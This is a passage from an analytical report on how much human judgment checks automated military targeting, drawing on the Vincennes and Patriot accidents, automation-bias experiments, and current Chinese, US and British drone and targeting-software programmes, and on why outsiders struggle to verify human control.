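The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter. A sailor picked up a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only once, and it may have come from another aircraft, because the sailor's equipment kept listening near the airfield unless he moved its range setting by hand. The airliner also did not answer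 radio warnings.

Aegis recorded the airliner climbing. But in the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

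The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner. He had learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, but General George Crist, then head of Central Command, put the captain's actual decision time at less than a minute. The first false report that the airliner was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided.

A Navy medical team suggested that stress and fatigue had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who think they know what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. Bode and Watts point to the display instead. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, and the captain didn't know. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen a plane that really was descending. The radar data were accurate,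 but the system made it easy to read the wrong plane's data.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation agreed that the captain had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible and doubted that the altitude report had been decisive. Crist thought the report might have been pivotal. He issued the adviser a letter of censure, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn.

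The crew believed one another over a machine that showed the correct altitude, so this was hardly a simple case of automation bias. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data through a link with the Vincennes. Its captain held fire because the aircraft, in words Bode and Watts quote, "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". So it was possible to judge the data correctly. The Sides may have been under less pressure, though, since the investigation describes the Vincennes and another frigate as the ships fighting the gunboats.

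### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crewmen. The Patriot's screen showed the aircraft as a radar-homing missile heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

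The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They couldn't easily ask what else was in the sky, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

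The British inquiry listed training and the rules of engagement among the causes, along with the missing communications, the fault on the Tornado and poor planning of its route. It did not single out the crew, who had followed those rules. It also criticised the software's criteria for recognising this kind of missile, because they covered types from all over the world and could have been narrowed to the threat from Iraq.

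After this accident, Patriot commanders tried to add a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person made them ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for much of the previous 35 years.

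On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused them to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the F-18's pilot was killed.

A person had to act before this missile could launch, which would satisfy many descriptions of human control. But the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

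The Army's instruction to trust the system would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles but mistook one flight in every thousand for a missile. It would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would have been wrong. The error rate is invented, and many of those flights never came near a Patriot. But the example shows why a crew can be wrong to trust an alarm even when the software classifies nearly every flight correctly.

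People can also make this mistake with little help from software. In January 2020 a crew from Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. The Guards' own account is that an operator mistook it for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Bode and Watts think the crew were probably operating in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would have told them apart.

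### Nine thousand volunteers

Accidents can show how checking fails but not how often, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator correctly overrules a computer. In experiments, researchers can count both the failures and the successes.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten images of partly or fully obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each suggestion was randomly right or wrong.

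People switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion, but many of the suggestions confirmed their first answer. If the suggestions were right half the time, they would have disagreed with the first answer in about half the rounds, however good the person was at the task. People would then have switched to the suggested answer in up to 46 per cent of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They measured familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (a short quiz) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications), and estimated how likely people were to switch after a suggestion from the algorithm:

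| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits their theory, but most of the differences are modest. The drop among the top scorers is based on only 25 respondents, those who answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Switching also isn't always a mistake, yet someone who gives up a wrong answer after good advice counts the same as someone who gives up a right answer after bad advice.

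A separate analysis in the study's appendix comes closer to measuring judgment. It compares how often people switched from a wrong answer to a right one with how often they did the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right rose from around 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. People switching more or less blindly would score about 50 per cent, so the rise suggests that some people could tell good advice from bad. But it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would have the same effect, because those who already know about it may differ in other ways.

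*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested trust under higher, though simulated, stakes. Participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill them, with a robot giving advice. When the robot disagreed with them at random, participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill. Because the robot's disagreement contained no information about the target, these reversals are clearer evidence of misplaced trust than switching in the aircraft experiment. Deferring to the robot could still have been sensible for participants who believed it saw things they had missed.

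### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the people with the least AI background changed their answers less often than those with a little. People who did well in practice also tended to keep their own answers, and those who got every practice round right changed theirs after 18 per cent of the algorithm's suggestions, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

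*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found plenty of distrust of the robot adviser. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with its suggestion but gave their own reasons, for instance that fewer people would die, and none mentioned following it blindly. These are people's own accounts of their thinking, though, and few people would say they follow anything blindly or be as frank as the Israeli officer who called himself a "stamp of approval."

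Distrusting a machine's moral judgment may also do little to protect people from its factual mistakes. An officer might refuse to let a program decide whether a farmer's life is worth risking, yet accept its label for the object under a tarpaulin. If that label is "rocket launcher", the moral question looks much easier. The officer could then feel fully in charge of a decision that the software had mostly settled.

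Rejecting more of a machine's recommendations lowers the error rate among those approved only if the reviewer is better than chance at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose software nominates 100 sites, ten of them wrongly, and a reviewer who can't tell the difference rejects 20. On average, two of the rejected sites will be mistakes and 18 will be real targets. The remaining 80 will include eight mistakes, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is exercising good judgment.

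Holding fire can also get people killed. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the Stark's captain decided not to engage it. The fighter hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, and the captain of the Vincennes was operating under the looser rules. The Stark's case shows why commanders may not want crews to be suspicious of every warning, although its captain wasn't rejecting a computer's advice.

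### Training and organisation

After 2003 the Army changed how it trained Patriot crews. Trainees now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He gave no before-and-after error rates, so there is no way to tell how much the training helped.

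Even good training may not overcome boredom. An Army general described the Patriot crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. A system that works well for months makes this harder, because its operators get used to finding nothing wrong.

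*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown's CSET, compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. It also finds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible. The Army had taught its crews to trust the Patriot's classifications, whereas Crowe stressed in 1988 that people using Aegis still had to judge an aircraft's type themselves.

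The comparison seems to favor the Navy's approach, but it is not a controlled test. The two systems do different jobs in different places, and an Aegis crew shot down the Iranian airliner. Leaving identification to people protects against wrong labels from the software but not against wrong labels from colleagues.

### Screens, time and blame

Some mistakes are easier to prevent by changing the equipment than by changing the operator. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the captain wouldn't have to depend on someone shouting it. According to Bode and Watts, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. CSET finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent when engineers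 upgrade a system.

Two recent works look for causes that arise before the equipment reaches its users. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes several military accidents, including those involving the Vincennes and, in 2003, the Patriots, partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the longer the computer ran, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Specialists had already written a fix, but it wasn't a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. More contact with the crews might have corrected that expectation.

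*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Certification at that stage could reveal design flaws such as a screen that hides the altitude, but the second Patriot shootdown suggests that "largely fixed" is too strong. Commanders changed the firing procedure within days, using the same equipment, and the new procedure could fail in a new way. Certification would have to cover procedures as well as machines, and would have to be repeated when the procedures changed.

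In the aircraft experiment, harder rounds raised switching after AI suggestions by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft in the images, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure. Telling people that the algorithm had undergone "extensive testing and training", rather than that it was still being tested, raised switching by only 1.7 points. If reviewers in a targeting cell react similarly, a warning that their software is experimental may not make them much more careful.

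The Tornado case is better evidence that time matters, since the Patriot crew would probably have recognised their mistake from the aircraft's later movements. But they thought a missile was coming at them, and waiting could have killed them. Someone reviewing a building as a target can usually wait if it will still be there tomorrow. The accidents are therefore a stronger argument for slowing down planned strikes than for slowing down air defence.

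None of these studies measured whether the threat of blame makes people check more carefully, and the accidents suggest it could make them either more or less careful. The Vincennes adviser's censure lasted about two weeks. The Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F-18 case for failing to stop a launch that he hadn't realised he was ordering, but a reprimand wouldn't teach the next officer what the order does. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews launched no more missiles in that war, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley says the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the fight.

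### Would trained crews do better?

Horowitz and Kahn thought ordinary adults were a reasonable substitute for military staff, because identifying the aircraft was a simple task that low-ranking personnel might do, and they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. But their volunteers averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are almost guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Trained analysts should be more accurate to begin with, so they should have more reason to keep their own answers when the machine disagrees.

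*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy and among the general public. Cadets are closer than a random adult to the people who will use these systems, but they are still students, so the comparison can't show how an experienced crew would behave after weeks of poor sleep.

In other ways, the experiments may make checking look easier than it is. Their advisers were often wrong, which gave people a chance to notice, whereas an army would hope to use software that is rarely wrong. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row may check the next one less carefully. The volunteers also judged one image at a time with one adviser. In a real headquarters, colleagues can all rely on the same wrong label, as they did before the Minab strike, and their agreement can seem to confirm it.

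Real crews have advantages too. They can call another unit, ask for a second image or, for a planned strike, wait until morning. The battery that shot down the Tornado was dangerous partly because it couldn't call another unit. Current targeting software could make people's checks better or worse. The aircraft experiment gave people only a suggestion. A language model can write a summary of a file so persuasive that people miss its errors, but it can also help them by flagging that the newest photograph in the file is eight years old.

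Soldiers probably share volunteers' tendency to defer to a machine's confident recommendations, because trained Patriot crews did so with lives at stake, but the percentages measured in volunteers don't apply to soldiers. Few public experiments have tested serving staff on current targeting software, so there is no good estimate of how many bad targets they would catch. An armed force could get an estimate by mixing target files it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' work during an exercise, without telling them which. It would need to count the good targets they rejected as well as the bad ones they caught, and repeat the test at the pace expected in the first week of a war.

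## Systems in development in China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere

When an armed force has not yet used a system in combat, outsiders have no strikes to investigate and must rely on plans, demonstrations and exercises. These sources can show what role a government intends people to play, or what it wants others to believe about that role. Engineers can still change the system before it is used in war.

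### Swarms on Chinese television

On 20 January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported a test in which a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) attributes the test to the National University of Defence Technology, which is affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The trade site DroneXL (2026) adds that the drones were fixed-wing and were launched at the same time from several vehicles. According to NDTV, they could fly in formation and divide tasks among themselves.

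All three articles relay the same broadcast, so they don't confirm one another. DroneXL called the test a technical milestone at a scale that American systems had not publicly matched. That may be true of launching and flying so many aircraft together, but "control" could mean different things. If the soldier marked eight trucks and the software assigned drones to each, a person chose the targets. If the software also found the trucks, the soldier may only have chosen where the swarm should look.

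On 25 March CCTV showed another swarm system, Atlas, also with one controller. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a demonstration with three similar-looking targets in a strike zone. Telling them apart would be a reasonable test of recognition software, but the targets had been placed there, and the footage doesn't rule out that the crew had loaded a picture of the right one beforehand.

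China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state-owned company, claims that one person can control 96 drones with a system that is probably Atlas. In a state-media video quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the company's engineers said the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls" and, without any signal, "still know how to complete the mission together". The institute thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry add some credibility, but they add only a little, because those companies also have reasons to exaggerate. The institute says one small firm is probably seeking PLA contracts.

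The engineers' claim is also hard to reconcile with China's position at the UN, which accepts highly autonomous weapons if people can suspend them at any time. These drones supposedly carry on after losing their signal, when nobody could suspend them.

Television is only one source on Chinese military AI, and other sources are better for some purposes:

| Source | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
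|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What the PLA wants to buy, sometimes in technical detail | The supplier may never deliver it, and secret purchases stay out of public notices |
| Military journals | How officers and engineers think people and machines should share the work | An author may be arguing for an idea that commanders have rejected |
| State television | That some version of the equipment exists | Editors choose the footage, and viewers rarely see who picked the target |
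| Arms fairs | What companies hope to export | Sales staff exaggerate, and the PLA's own version may differ |
| Exercises | Whether ordinary troops can operate the system | Organisers may tell the troops in advance what they will find |

Procurement notices may be the most useful of these for finding out about command software, since television is more likely to show a swarm than an officer accepting a ranked list of targets. If the PLA asked for a program that recommends targets and sends the order to fire once an operator confirms it, the notice would be good evidence that the buyer planned for a person to approve each attack. It would not show how long the operator would have to decide, or whether a later version would drop the requirement. A notice that didn't mention confirmation would be weak evidence that the buyer didn't want it, since engineers might take it for granted.

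The broadcasts are therefore weak evidence for the view of Ross Coffman, a retired American general, that China aims to replace humans with AI. They show that China wants viewers to think one soldier can direct a large swarm, and that some of its engineers are proud of drones that can operate without people, but they don't show what rules China has about who may approve an attack.

### What one operator can decide

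The operator-to-machine ratio compares the number of people supervising a group of machines with the number of machines. One person to 200 drones sounds like very little human involvement, but how little depends on how many decisions reach that person. Suppose each drone finds one possible target every ten minutes, and the operator has to approve or refuse each one:

| Drones | Possible targets in ten minutes | Time for each decision |
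|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 96 | 96 | About 6 seconds |
| 200 | 200 | 3 seconds |

With 96 drones, the operator would have less time for each one than the volunteers in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, who had at least seven seconds for each aircraft. By the same arithmetic, an operator who needs 30 seconds to make a responsible decision can supervise at most 20 of these drones.

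Grouping the targets gives the operator more time for each decision but no more time for each vehicle. If the software sorts 200 possible targets into 20 groups of ten, the operator again has 30 seconds for each decision, but that is still an average of three seconds per vehicle. This may not matter for ten bombers parked on one airfield. But ten vehicles on a road outside a village could include a bus, and an operator who approves the whole group in 30 seconds may never look at it.

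A real swarm could be much easier to supervise than the table suggests, because many of its drones may carry cameras or jammers instead of warheads, and most may find nothing. It could also be harder, because drones that arrive together tend to find things at about the same time.

The published ratio may also leave out other people who make decisions. The Chinese reports describe a single soldier or controller, but not who planned the mission, what they loaded into the drones, or whether analysts check what the swarm finds.

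Targeting software also stretches people's attention. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that software could let small army teams make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". In a team of 20 sharing the work equally, each person would make one decision every 72 seconds. Many tactical decisions don't involve killing anyone, and 72 seconds may be plenty of time to move a camera drone, but it would be very little time to decide whether a barn contains a rocket launcher or farm machinery.

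### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon will soon have an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will have a strong reason to reduce the number of operators per drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of a branch of the armed forces, and to both buy and operate drones.

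To fly 10,000 drones at once, the command would need 10,000 pilots if each flew one drone, but only 500 people if each controlled 20. According to the planning memo of 30 November, the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Cheap drones help with that, but less so if each needs its own trained pilot.

That is an inference from the command's incentives, since neither Hegseth's announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, covers who will approve strikes. Little can be inferred from the omission, because the memo is a single page of deadlines, such as nominating a commander by 7 January 2027, and nobody would expect it to contain targeting rules. The command will also come under Directive 3000.09, in whatever form the Pentagon reissues it.

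Officials plan to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026. Lawmakers could then ask how many drones one person will supervise and what that person will have to approve. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Lawmakers who hold back a bill until they get answers may therefore have less leverage than they expect.

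How the command works could affect human control more than its size. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, aims to link troops with engineers and entrepreneurs to keep adapting weapons quickly, and to move spending decisions closer to frontline units. This makes sense against an enemy who changes jamming methods every few weeks.

It also makes the operator's role harder to track. In March, for example, a drone might only be able to follow a truck that its operator has marked. An update in May could let it look for another truck if the first one disappears. The drone would look the same and the crew would launch it the same way, but it could now select a target that nobody chose. Officials who reviewed the March version would need to know about the update and review it before the unit used it.

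### Why Swarm Forge counts as semi-autonomous

In his May statement to Congress, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Swarm Forge as "a semi-autonomous swarm development program". His office is testing it with two other Pentagon teams, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and Drone Dominance. If he meant "semi-autonomous" as the directive defines it, an operator will have to select the individual targets or the specific group that the swarm attacks.

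A swarm could meet that condition and still make many decisions itself. An operator could select all twelve tanks in a formation, and the drones could then decide among themselves which tank each would hit, in what order, and whether to send a second drone after a tank that survived. But if the tanks scattered before the drones arrived, the swarm would face the problem in Just Security's hypothetical case.

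Stanley may also have used the word loosely, since he was summarising seven programmes in a few pages. The label still matters, because the directive's senior reviews are meant for autonomous weapons, and semi-autonomous ones generally don't need them. A development team therefore has a reason to describe its swarm as semi-autonomous, and possibly to build it that way.

Elsewhere in the statement, Stanley said the Pentagon was analysing training and combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large swarms, which would give troops "comprehensive decision support". In the same sentence, Stanley promised greater effectiveness "through autonomous warfare". A swarm of camera drones that reports to a commander is decision support. If some of the drones carry warheads, it matters what happens between the report and the explosion, and the statement doesn't cover that.

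Better evidence may exist inside the Pentagon. Another of Stanley's programmes, Ender's Foundry, uses data from live exercises to simulate battles and improve how people and machines work together. Such simulations could measure how many drones a person can supervise before failing to notice a bus among trucks, but Stanley gave no such figure.

### Britain's targeting web

Britain is spending heavily on targeting software, but its officials still disagree about how much the software will change. In *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence budgeted £1.8 billion over four years for a Digital Targeting Web, which will link sensors and weapons to the people or programs that make decisions. The plan also puts £370 million into Project Asgard, the Army's system for finding and striking targets at long range.

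The web is officially decision-support software. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives two hypothetical examples of its use. In the first, a warship detects drones heading for a British base and destroys some of them. The system passes the data to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot down the rest.

In the second example, a radar picks up what may be an enemy tank. The system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in range. A person presumably approves the strike, but POST doesn't mention it, and the drone has confirmed only where the tank is. Each example suggests a different level of human involvement in the web.

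British forces have already practised with parts of the system. The Army took a prototype of Asgard to an exercise in Estonia in 2025. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that the Army used the targeting web in another exercise, with hundreds of soldiers, in May 2026. According to the investment plan, Asgard has reduced the time that British troops in Estonia need to detect a target, decide and strike. The plan gives no figure for how much of the reduction came from spending less time on the decision.

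The best evidence of what officials intend is a set of slides they showed to defence companies in March. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, quote one of the strategic principles as "automation by default, human by exception". This would be harmless and overdue for copying coordinates between computers, but if it applied to approving strikes, people would be on the loop at best, stepping in only when something looked wrong. The wording doesn't make clear which the ministry meant, and Tollast and colleagues found that staff often lacked a shared understanding of how their own jobs would change. One senior policymaker told them that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades.

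Another principle on the slides is that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this misunderstands the purpose of safeguards, because an extra check takes time even when software does it. They are right about a lawyer reading a file before a strike, but their argument is weaker for checks that staff complete in advance. If lawyers have already decided which types of target an officer may attack near a village, that officer may need fewer calls to headquarters later. However, advance checks can't catch a mistake about what is at the target on the day of the strike.

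Some of the officers and officials interviewed for the paper doubted that they needed such rigorous safeguards, since Britain's enemies don't feel bound by them. Others at the ministry said they were trying to increase speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". One European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, nearly nine times the daily average that American forces struck in Iran. A team of 60 reviewers working ten hours a day would have 12 minutes for each target.

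People would still decide on strikes in such a war, but Tollast and colleagues expect that most of those decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders, whereas British ministers have grown used to following sensitive strikes closely. A captain in the field may know the ground better than a minister in London, but will have less time, fewer advisers and perhaps no working link to anyone who has seen the whole file on the target.

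### Armed drones and the November criticism

The investment plan also provides £220 million for Project NYX, which will deliver up to 24 "armed autonomous drones" by 2030 to operate alongside Apache attack helicopters. Another £100 million will go to an AI taskforce whose work includes swarms. "Autonomous" might mean only that the drones fly themselves. The ministry's scale of autonomy, which POST describes, runs from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". If the Apache's two crew members are to approve the drones' attacks, they will have to do so while flying the helicopter and fighting.

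The plan's chapters on autonomy and AI give budgets and delivery dates but don't specify who would approve a strike. Policy frameworks for responsible use are promised for later. Britain already has rules on military AI, but companies may be well into designing these systems before the new frameworks appear.

In May the Financial Times published *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and that "we'll stick to them". The rules require "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That doesn't mean a person must approve each attack, so Britain could allow strikes without individual approval and still keep Carns's promise.

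*Killing By Code*, a briefing from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". It reports that 26 companies have won contracts to develop software for the "Decide" part of Army targeting. The ministry's tender asked for software to support people's decisions, although the contract's name sounds like a plan to hand decisions to machines. A change of government has not slowed the work. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October that the new government had committed itself even more strongly to its ambitions for AI.

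On 13 November Iain Overton, of the charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties (Overton 2026, *Autonomous military targeting*). He also criticised the ministry's failure to record civilian harm, which is easier to test. If reviewers using Asgard approved 200 strikes and nobody investigated who had died, the ministry could not know whether the reviewers had caught the software's mistakes or approved them. Tollast and colleagues report that the ministry has itself highlighted weaknesses in its policies for reducing and responding to civilian harm.

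POST wrote in 2026 that Britain does not use lethal autonomous weapons. The statement covers current forces, and Britain has at times defined the term very narrowly, so it is weak evidence of how the ministry will configure the NYX drones in 2030.

### When announcements overstate or understate autonomy

Companies seeking contracts and armies trying to frighten their rivals tend to exaggerate the autonomy of their systems. A demonstration may depend on a cleared range, known targets and technicians off camera, and a swarm that works in those conditions may fail when its signals are jammed. An announcement that a system needs only one operator may also leave out a roomful of planners.

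The same people may understate autonomy when they want to reassure voters, allies or reviewers. "Decision support" is accurate for a program that lists targets, even if the officer reading the list has three seconds for each entry. "Semi-autonomous" can be accurate for a swarm that picks its own order of attack. Governments also keep some capabilities secret. The British investment plan, for example, leaves out some programmes because they are too sensitive to publish.

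A system can also become less autonomous before it enters service. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun did when buyers asked for safeguards, so anyone judging it by its first design would overestimate its autonomy in use.

If Turkey's procurement chief was right about both the use and the capability of the Kargu-2 drone, a description of how Turkish crews use it today would understate what it could do if their orders changed.

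## Why outsiders cannot see human involvement, and what could be verified

Two armies with the same drones, targeting software and published policy could each destroy a barn after very different amounts of human review. In one army, an analyst might spend an hour on the file before an officer approves the strike. In the other, an officer might click "approve" after four seconds. A journalist who visited both barns, read both press statements and took apart both wrecked drones would probably find no difference.

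Sceptics conclude that public evidence cannot establish how much humans are involved in any country's attacks. They can accept much of what researchers have found about particular weapons, such as that a Patriot battery can fire automatically. Their claim is about how much people usually check, and nearly all the evidence on that comes from the armed forces, companies that sell to them, their enemies, or a few insiders who chose to talk.

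The sceptics are largely right about recent wars, but investigators with access to records have sometimes done much better. In the American inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown, for example, investigators could check the crew's reports against the ship's data. Investigators can partly reconstruct what people did if they are allowed to read records kept at the time.

### Reviews the Pentagon won't discuss

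Some military secrecy is easy to justify. An enemy that knew which shapes a drone's software looks for could disguise its trucks, and one that knew the rules of engagement could exploit them. But armed forces also withhold facts that would be much less useful to an enemy.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review set out in the directive on autonomy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that the department stopped giving such answers after the directive was revised in 2023. One official said at a conference that the new process had started, but that the subject was "not unclassified". When DefenseScoop asked whether silence was now official policy, a spokesperson repeated that the department couldn't comment on particular weapons, and gave no reason. Little had changed by June 2026,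 according to DefenseScoop.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers have turned down ten weapons, approved everything, or reviewed very few because developers call their weapons semi-autonomous. An enemy would learn almost nothing about how a weapon works from the total number of reviews. While the number of reviews is small, an enemy might be able to work out which weapon was reviewed, for example if the total rose from zero to one just after a well-known drone finished its trials. Publishing yearly totals after a delay would mostly prevent this.

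### Software, switches and wreckage

Even an inspector who could examine a weapon freely would struggle to show that it needs a person's approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on autonomous weapons. They point out that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch, and they thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. An inspector who read every line of a drone's code still wouldn't know whether it would run the same code the next day, or whether the army had another version stored elsewhere.

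By measuring neutrons from the warheads, nuclear inspectors could tell a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, find no equivalent test for AI. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept about what harm a model might do.

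That is discouraging for anyone trying to predict how recognition software will behave in war. It matters less for finding out whether a person ordered a particular attack, because a record made at the time could show this even if nobody could explain the software.

Gubrud and Altmann also thought an army would struggle to hide a large programme of autonomous weapons, because it would have to develop and test them extensively before relying on them. This is plausible for a swarm meant to stop a tank division, but less so for a handful of cheap drones. The Ukrainian quadcopter test near Chasiv Yar, if it happened as described, took about two years to become public.

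Someone watching an attack usually can't tell which mode the weapon is in. A drone that a pilot steers into a truck may follow much the same path as one that found the truck by itself. Radio monitoring helps only a little. A video signal suggests that someone could have been watching, but doesn't show that they chose the target. Radio silence could mean that the drone was searching on its own, or that a pilot had marked the truck before the link dropped.

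Wreckage is similarly limited, because anyone who approved the strike did so at a console or in an office that may be hundreds of kilometres from the crater. A recovered drone might still contain a useful flight log. But if software recommended the target and an aircraft dropped an ordinary bomb on it, the debris contains no trace of the software.

### Honest answers that don't match

Two officials can honestly give different answers about the same weapon because, as Just Security observes, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Gubrud and Altmann find a related problem in the American rule that an operator must "select" the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. They ask whether the operator has to move a cursor onto the target or can just say "Go" when the screen shows only one group.

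One definition they suggest, much wider than the American one, would count a weapon as autonomous if it performs any part of an engagement independently, such as tracking the target. A Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would then be autonomous, although it would probably be semi-autonomous under the American directive. A defence minister asked how many autonomous weapons the army had could truthfully answer "none" or "thousands", depending on the definition.

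Companies' and ministries' answers are also unreliable because they often have reasons to exaggerate autonomy or play it down. Reading several answers doesn't help if everyone giving them has the same incentive.

### What a supplier can see

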